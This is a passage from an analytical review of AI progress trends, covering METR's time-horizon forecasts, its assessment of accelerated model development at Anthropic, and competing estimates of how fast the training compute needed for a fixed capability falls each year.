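The sigmoid fit the past better, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because they chose the sigmoid to minimise this error, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squaring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to recent models. Missing GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 10% adds 188 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a five-minute horizon by 10% adds 0.25.

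The simple sigmoid is wrong, because later models have exceeded its ceiling. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and GPT-5 came out two months after that point. If the curve passes near GPT-5, its ceiling must be less than about four and a half hours, which is twice GPT-5's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, the date on the paper, has a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had enlarged its task suite in the meantime, but the effect of that change is far too small to explain the difference.

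Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to dismiss:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is the ability a model has without reasoning, "reasoning" is the quality of its reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The fit put the base curve's inflection in November 2024 and the reasoning curve's in June 2026. The paper proves that a product of S-curves with staggered inflections can keep growing rapidly until the last one inflects, and then levels off. A series of inventions whose gains each level off can therefore look like one long exponential, as long as new inventions keep arriving.

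This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November measurements show no such plateau, although a few months is a short test. The argument that continued exponential growth depends on further breakthroughs still stands, because a past trend doesn't guarantee them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a second speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Some of the benchmark scores were for unreleased models, which METR couldn't try for itself.

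Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader statement than METR's. The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's estimates vary considerably:

| Basis | Current rate ÷ earlier rate |
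|---|---|
| Judgement of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed spread of task difficulty produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit about equally well. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the later increase. METR says the drop to 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

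The conclusion of a twofold speed-up rests partly on METR's judgement of evidence that the public can't see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions and to describe the important redactions.

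An earlier report suggests how much such omissions can matter. Brinsa recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

Analysts also disagree about whether Anthropic's scores jumped once or began rising faster. A jump brings progress forward once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead. The likeliest source of a jump is Mythos, a class of models above Anthropic's Opus line. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a jump at Mythos with no change in pace fits the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted METR's data and found that a jump combined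 with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. If so, less of the gain would carry forward into future years.

### One speed-up at each company

The frontier as a whole didn't speed up twice. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* raised this objection to the prevailing account after METR's assessment appeared. According to that account, OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company led the field after its own speed-up, so each in turn set the pace of the frontier. If the frontier had doubled its pace both times, it would now be moving four times as fast as at first, and the ECI shows no such increase.

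As a rough check, the next table gives the rise in the best public score on Epoch AI's list, in ECI points, over each year ending 1 July. The list has no Anthropic model from before July 2023.

| Year to 1 July | OpenAI | Anthropic | All developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6 | – | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 18.7 | 13.0 | 17.5 |
| 2026 | 14.2 | 19.5 | 15.0 |

OpenAI's fastest year was the year it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's came a year later. The frontier advanced at about the same pace in both years. This fits nostalgebraist's description, but the public scores are weak evidence for it. Without Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's gain in the latest year would be only 14.7 points, and the 90% interval for that model's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

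Based on the lab-by-lab pattern, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning that OpenAI saw in 2024, arriving later. Many commentators instead attribute it to coding agents that help Anthropic's researchers, but nobody explained OpenAI's speed-up that way, because agents were then too weak.

One difficulty is that Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so a delay until late 2025 would have to come from the scale of its reinforcement learning rather than from when it introduced the method. METR also guesses that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher quoted in METR's assessment preferred an explanation unrelated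 to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

### More input or better use of it

Even a perfect record of scores and dates couldn't settle the argument, because different combinations of inputs and methods can produce the same record. In the made-up example with constant growth rates, compute grew 4× a year and software efficiency 3×, which added 10.8 points to the index. Because that index is logarithmic, doubling the gain requires effective compute to grow 12 × 12, or 144, times a year. Any of these combinations would do it:

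| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in software efficiency per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 48× | 3× | 21.6 |
| 16× | 9× | 21.6 |
| 4× | 36× | 21.6 |

A graph of the index against time would look the same in all three cases, but the prospects for continued progress would differ. Compute growth of 48× a year would soon run into limits on money and chips, while efficiency growth would last as long as researchers kept finding improvements.

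The cause of the 2024 break is unclear. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, developers began to scale up inference compute, expanded reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. These changes included both new methods and more computation, and we can't separate their effects using the date of the break alone. The cause of the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026 is unclear for the same reason.

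In spring 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos represented six months of progress on Anthropic's index in only two months. Todd considered four explanations: chance or catching up with rivals, an unusually large increase in training compute, agentic skills that generalise to longer tasks, and faster research with the help of AI. The first two seemed most likely. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggested it was about five times as large, and Anthropic couldn't have sustained increases of that size.

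Outsiders could only guess how much compute Anthropic used to train Mythos. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that it was about 10^27 FLOP, roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict, but possibly above the trend for Anthropic's own models. METR later had access to Anthropic's compute data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

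That finding rules out only one of several inputs. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. AI assistance also uses inference compute. By dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph, token spending per researcher there doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile, probably at list prices. A company can therefore make better use of its training compute by spending much more on the research behind each model.

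*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the doubling must plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Benchmark scores and release dates can test whether progress doubled, but attributing the doubling to AI requires figures on compute, staff and experiments that outsiders don't have.

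## Training compute needed for a fixed level of capability

Researchers separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs by estimating how much less training compute a given level of capability needs each year. Most central estimates of this growth in software efficiency fall between 3× and 20× a year, but the full range is far wider. Every estimation method needs each model's release date, capability and training compute, and the compute figure is often missing or a guess.

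### A scaling law with a term for the date

The figure people quoted for years comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered published results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had enough information to use. They measured output by loss on three standard text collections, the Penn Treebank and two taken from Wikipedia.

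They began with the Chinchilla form of the scaling law, which treats the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) separately, and made each part shrink with time:

loss = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−at) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, E is the floor, and a and b measure how quickly methods improve. If a is positive, a model of unchanged size gets better each year, just as if it had more parameters. The algebra gives the exact equivalence, because (1 ÷ N^α) × e^(−at) equals 1 ÷ (N × e^(at/α))^α. "Effective" parameters therefore grow at a continuous rate of a/α a year, and effective data at b/β. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates add:

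growth rate of software efficiency = a/α + b/β

halving time of required compute = ln 2 ÷ (a/α + b/β)

The fitted values were a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040. The growth rate is then 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 a year, and the halving time is 0.693 ÷ 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published median, which comes from refitting the law to resampled data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year (interval about 1.8 to 6.3), which most people round to 3.

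Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the data term, but this split is unreliable because neither a nor b differs significantly from zero on its own. When resampling raised one, it lowered the other, and only the total stayed clearly positive.

The equation was one of about 90 versions that Ho and colleagues compared by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. Their preferred version sets the floor E to zero because the data were not enough to estimate it reliably, and including E made little difference. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI now lists the study with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× a year, calculated from updated data.

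The estimate is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts efficiency growth at 2× to 6× a year, based on a 2024 study, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses the 8.4-month figure as one of its four estimates. However, the estimate is best treated as a historical figure, because it covers only pretraining and stops before reasoning models existed.

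Even as a description of the past, the trend involves a good deal of extrapolation. It implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in the dataset. They could hardly have done so, since nobody in 2014 trained a model with anything like the compute used in 2023.

### Holding the recipe fixed

Compute and methods improved together, so a single equation fitted to all models has trouble telling them apart. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which also produced the ECI, Ho and colleagues tried to get around this by using families of models. The members of a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The equation is

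capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the capability that extra compute buys when methods stay the same, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The procedure has three steps:

1. Within each family, plot capability against the logarithm of compute and take the slope as k.
2. Using that k, work out b for every other model from its capability and compute.
3. Find how fast b rises among frontier models. If it rises by Δb in a year, required compute falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

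Three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so required compute fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. (These are the paper's original units, in which the frontier rose by 0.55 a year.) The families disagreed:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in required compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
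| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A low k means that capability rises little with added compute, so more of the observed progress is attributed to software. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest difference in this slope makes a large difference to the estimate. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different, and kept it because they had no good reason to drop it.

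Other analyses of much the same data widen the range of estimates. Estimating k from all models at once gives only 2.7× a year at the capability frontier. This is probably too low, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the gains from software. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20× a year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied a similar idea to METR's time horizons. They found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Combining this with their model of how research compute produces better methods, they estimated about 3.5× a year. They converted most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the lines flattened somewhat for the largest models.

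### A line through the cheapest models

The most direct method is to pick a score and find the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute over time gives the yearly reduction. This method doesn't require a scaling law.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The compute figures came from Epoch AI, and the scores from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates by averaging ten benchmarks. Scher repeated the exercise at every fifth point on the index:

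| Score to reach | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in required compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 6× |

The median is 16×. A weighted average of the slopes gives 57×, which the title rounds to "60×". Scher chose the weights by judgement and set them to zero for the last three rows. Without the row for a score of 45, the average would be about 25×. Scher's overall estimate was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

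A made-up case shows how a line can become as steep as 30,000×. Suppose three models reach the same score over six months:

| Model | Month | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 × 10^24 |
| B | 3 | 6 × 10^24 |
| C | 6 | 3 × 10^24 |

The best-fitting line falls by a factor of 3.3 in half a year, or 11× a year. If the estimate for C was too high and the developer really used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the rate becomes 44× a year. A twofold error in one model's compute estimate changes the yearly rate fourfold because the half-year fall is squared to get a yearly rate. If the same three models were spread evenly over three years, the same error would change the yearly rate by only 26%. Each error matters more when the record is shorter, and capability levels near the frontier always have short records.

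Real models can produce more extreme estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that naively drawing a line through the two models would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million, times a year. The gap arose because xAI used compute less efficiently than OpenAI, not because anyone's methods improved fivefold in that month.

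Scher checked the estimates by removing one record-setting model at a time and recalculating. For a score of 10, which has only three such models, the yearly fall in required compute ranged from 1.2× to 10 million×, depending on which model was removed. For a score of 20, which has eight, it ranged from about 8× to 33×. The trends based on more models therefore suggest rates well above 3×, although the average across all trends is sensitive to which models are included.

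Picking the model that used the least training compute each time also selects for errors, because any model whose compute was badly underestimated looks like a record. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of incorrect entries for a couple of models, which Scher then fixed.

One commenter objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods by using more compute. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×. The commenter withdrew the claim but still called the method unreliable. The two disagreed less than they had expected. For one capability level, the commenter forecast that required compute would fall about 13-fold over the following year, and Scher forecast 20-fold.

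Ho and colleagues had used nearly the same method as a check in an appendix. Their results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. Two overlapping bands of capability, 1.2 to 1.5 and 1.4 to 1.7, gave 400× and 10×. Ho and colleagues therefore trusted the estimates from model families more. Scher thought this odd, because those estimates rest on just 12 models.

### Catching up and moving ahead

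A fall in the training compute needed to reach GPT-4's level shows how quickly other developers can match GPT-4. Scher calls this catch-up progress and claims to measure only that. It doesn't show how much a developer who already has the best model would gain from better methods.

Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because nobody has tried to match the best model of 2026 using the methods of 2023, so the compute this would take is unknown. Researchers can only train smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate. Anson Ho, the lead researcher on both papers described above, raised a related problem in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). Progress can be measured as the extra compute old methods need to match new ones, or as the compute new methods save in matching old ones. The two measures agree only if the gain in efficiency is the same at every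 scale.

Catch-up rates may overstate the value of better software at the frontier, because later developers have advantages. They can train on a strong model's output, a technique called distillation, and they know that the result is possible and often roughly how to get it. The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than necessary, as Grok 4 did. But catch-up rates may understate the value of better software if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, because old methods might then need an enormous amount of compute to match a new model.

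Distillation is the clearest example of how the compute needed for a fixed level of capability can fall without letting developers build a more capable model. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. Distilling the resulting model might reproduce its abilities with 10^24 FLOP, a tenfold gain in measured efficiency. But as Epoch AI notes, this doesn't let a developer with 10^25 FLOP build anything better than the original.

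In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. The compute needed for a low score (15% after allowing for guessing) fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. But they estimate that improvements in methods shared by all developers were worth only 7.5× in compute between the first and last parts of the period, or roughly 3.4× a year. Among the top models, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance to the amount of training compute.

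That last figure probably overstates how much compute contributed to progress at the frontier. The best early model in their data is Llama 2 70B, although the far stronger GPT-4 was already out. Starting from a smaller, weaker model inflates the measured growth in frontier compute, which is nearly 5,000-fold. The frontier can also advance with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

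Measured progress also depends on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured progress at a fixed compute budget. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of open-weight models exceed, then checked whether later models exceeded it more often. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, this top score had hardly changed by March 2025, but on competition mathematics it kept rising. Mertens and colleagues likewise found a larger shared gain on a mathematics test (11×) than on MMLU-Pro.

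This is a good reason not to apply one rate to every skill, but it is not strong evidence that software failed to improve on the other four. Most of the comparisons were between consecutive quarters. Even at 10× a year, efficiency rises only 1.8-fold in a quarter, and a test that looks only at the best few models could easily miss a change that small.

### What the compute figures leave out

The leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so many of the most important models are either missing from the data or represented by an outsider's guess. Leaving out efficient closed models can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction. It hides some of the progress, but it can also make a model that used more compute look like the first to reach a given level. For example, Scher notes that OpenAI's o1 reached the same level as Grok 3 earlier and plausibly with less compute.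 With a good estimate for o1, the trend line would have started lower and fallen less steeply.

Leaving out post-training compute causes a different error. Suppose an older model used 10^25 FLOP, all for pretraining, and an equally capable newer model used 2 × 10^24 for pretraining and another 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Counting only pretraining shows a fivefold gain, but total training compute fell only 2.5-fold. Scher believes that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of models in the dataset, which would make the error small. Grok 4 is an exception, and such exceptions are more common among recent frontier models.

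Reasoning models also use more inference compute. Scher compared a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters with one released seven and a half months later. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run on the tests because it generated many more tokens per answer. Some of the apparent saving in training therefore becomes a higher cost for users. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models brought a gain on science and mathematics benchmarks equivalent to using roughly ten times the training compute.

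Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another model, its teacher, so counting only the new model's training compute understates the total needed. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute, but it needed BERT as its teacher. Including the models known to be distilled changed the central Rosetta Stone estimate only from 6× to 5×. That is reassuring, but developers seldom disclose whether they used distillation, so nobody knows how many of the remaining models were also distilled.

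Developers may also train models to do well on the benchmarks. To test for this, Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and once from benchmarks they had not. The first set gave scores 0.12 units higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it would correspond to a twofold difference in compute, using k = 0.168. The distortion would happen once, not every year, but it would still matter for a trend line covering only a few months.

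Scher's index is also biased towards newer models because it includes tests of using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. An old model may therefore score badly on tasks its developers never intended it to do, and a newer model can then match its score with very little training compute.

### Whitfill's objection

In the 2024 equation, efficiency depends only on the date, which implies that every developer has equally good software on any given day. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can seriously distort the result, because developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

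Suppose the developers with the best methods also have the largest datasets. Their models are good for both reasons, but of the two, the equation includes only dataset size. The estimated effect of data is then too large, and the estimated rate of improvement in methods is too low. The error reverses if developers with good methods use less data because they need less. Large datasets then look less useful than they are, and too much of the improvement is attributed to the passage of time.

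Whitfill tested this on artificial data, using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. In these data, the true rate of improvement in data efficiency was 45% a year. The equation gave 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of the methods and the size of the dataset was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

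On real data, experiments that hold methods fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, while the 2024 study found 0.04. Since the growth rate of data efficiency is b/β, Whitfill's first guess is that the study's estimate of that rate could be nine times too high. If the same error applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the yearly gain would fall from 2.7× to about 1.1×.

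A correction that large is possible but far from established. Whitfill calls it a first pass and says that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already suggested that laws with small and large exponents are hard to tell apart over much of the range their data covers. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP.

The assumption of equal software is certainly false. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some major developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as a typical small developer. Microsoft had the highest figure, which may be partly due to distillation, since its small Phi models were trained largely on text generated by other models. Even after adjusting for date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

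The objection applies less to estimates from model families, because k comes from models with the same recipe. But the sample is tiny and comes mostly from one company. For a clearer answer, Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute and the methods themselves.

### The range of published estimates

Anson Ho reviewed the estimates, including those from Ho's own papers, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026). Ho puts the range at about 1.1× to 300× a year, including error bars, although the steepest line in one of those papers gives 400×. The main estimates are below, along with the figure from Mertens and colleagues.

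| Source | Models | Central estimate per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), model families | To 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), cheapest models | To 2025 | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2× to 200× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2× to 40× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | 3.4× | – |

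Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability, including post-training, falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At 10× a year, a level that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 FLOP a year from now. The same tenfold reduction would take more than three years at 2× a year and about seven months at 50×.

The central estimates agree, which gives some support to "several times a year", the most specific claim Ho makes with confidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) adds a guess of about 4× from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who can see data that outsiders can't. But most of the published estimates draw on overlapping models and Epoch AI's compute figures, so they could easily share the same errors. Ho also makes a simple check by comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from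 OpenAI. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

The best guess of 10× a year is near the high end of this evidence, and Ho finds its implications hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that, so Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better data and from methods that help more at larger scales.

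### Whether the rate has changed

The estimates in the table rise from 3× a year before 2023 to 10× or more since, but the studies differ too much to establish an acceleration. The older one measured pretraining loss, while most of the newer ones use benchmarks that also reflect post-training, and Scher's approach gives higher figures than a fitted equation would. Ho thinks a speed-up is possible but is unsure what the rate was before post-training became important.

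Comparisons within a single dataset are fairer but too weak to show whether the pace has changed. Ho and colleagues tested for a one-time change in pace at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after each date, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and concluded that their test could have missed a smaller one. The 95% interval for the halving time over the whole period spans a factor of three, so a doubling of the pace would fit inside it. Scher's results barely change when the data start in July 2024 (a median of 17× and a weighted average of about 70×), but most of the lines already depended on models from after that date.

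The acceleration in capability is also inconclusive on its own. Ho and colleagues searched their capability scores for a break and found one in April 2024, with the frontier rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. But the same procedure found an acceleration in 38% of artificial datasets that contained none.

If the break is real and k stayed at 0.168, effective compute grew e^(0.352/0.168), or 8×, a year before the break and 60× a year after it. If training compute grew 5× a year throughout, growth in software efficiency would have jumped from 1.6× to 12× a year. But if k doubled at the break, because the new methods make better use of each extra unit of compute, the same scores would imply no change in the growth rate of software efficiency. Telling these cases apart would require model families of known compute from both before and after the break, trained with the methods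 of the time. The main Rosetta Stone analysis uses only Meta's three Llama families. A variant adds Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but none of the four is a family of reasoning models.

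## Whether the efficiency gains come from new methods, scale or data

Controlled experiments suggest that, at least up to 2023, two changes of method accounted for most of the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss. These changes help more in larger training runs. Better data probably accounts for much of the efficiency gain on benchmarks. Both findings come from experiments at least a million times smaller than the largest training runs.

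### Testing methods one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation implied. They began with ablation experiments to see how much individual parts of a model contribute. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

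| Newer method | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| The AdamW rule for adjusting parameters instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the original sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05× |

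Even these modest figures overstate the combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the separate effects. Replacing one part of a well-matched set does extra damage because the other parts no longer fit it, so reversing changes one at a time exaggerates how much each one matters.

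All the tested changes together, including the Transformer, saved 7.9× over the design that came before the Transformer. Adding published estimates for three changes not included in the tests (splitting models into specialised parts, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and better datasets) would raise the total to about 76×. This leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

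The missing factor could come from scale-dependent improvements, which are changes of method whose efficiency gain grows with training compute. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. LSTMs were a leading design for language models before the Transformer.

The scaling curves for the Transformer and the LSTM had different slopes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that, in an early version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. In the latest revision, the scaling exponent is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Removing most of the Transformer's later refinements lowers its exponent only to 0.089, so those refinements made little difference to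 the slope.

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between model size and data. The 2020 scaling laws implied that a tenfold increase in compute should go into a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla researchers found in 2022 that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the compute savings from this correction grow with scale, from about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP to 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and more than 40× at 10^25. These savings apply only if developers had followed the earlier advice, which is unclear for many models.

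In the version for the ICML 2026 conference, Gundlach and colleagues account for a gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, with close to 90% of it from scale-dependent improvements. The latest revision cuts the total to 3,360×, which breaks down as follows:

| Source, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| The Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
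| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. On that basis a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one.

Either total could be wrong by a factor of several or more. Epoch AI points out that the training runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP (under 10^17 for the LSTMs), while the extrapolation went as far as 10^23. Over that range, a small error in a slope produces a large error in the total. The latest revision gives a total of 3,360×, but changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves at their measured position at 10^16 FLOP, could lower it to 485× or raise it to 35,860×.

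The slopes also depend on how well each design was tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The paper's near agreement with the older figure of 22,000× is therefore only weak evidence for either number. The finding that two changes account for most of the measured gain is more robust, because it held across the range of slopes they tested.

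### How scaling alone can look like better methods

Suppose there are only two methods, and that a model's score on some capability index rises with the logarithm of its training compute, C:

old method: score = 6 × log10(C ÷ 10^18)

new method: score = 9 × log10(C ÷ 10^18)

Every developer switches to the new method in year 0 and nobody invents anything afterwards. The compute used for the best model grows 4× a year.

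| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Efficiency gain over the old method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^22 | 36.0 | 10^24 | 100× |
| 1 | 4 × 10^22 | 41.4 | 8 × 10^24 | 200× |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 46.8 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 400× |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^23 | 52.3 | 5.1 × 10^26 | 800× |

In this example, the efficiency gain over the old method rises with the square root of compute. If compute quadruples every year, efficiency measured against the old method therefore doubles every year, without any new ideas.

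Estimates based on model families would be wrong in the same way if all the families used the old method. The slope for those families is 6 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a fourfold increase should add 3.6 points. The frontier rises by 5.4 points, and the analyst would attribute the other 1.8 to a doubling of software efficiency. If the analyst took the slope from models that use the new method, which is 9, they would find no software progress.

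Gundlach and colleagues find the same ambiguity in their own results. They examine a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some parts of the network for each token. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2× relative to ordinary Transformers.

A slowdown in compute would therefore reduce measured software progress even if researchers remained just as inventive. In the example, the effect would be:

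| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in measured efficiency | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2× | 5.4 |
| 2× | 1.4× | 2.7 |
| none | none | 0 |

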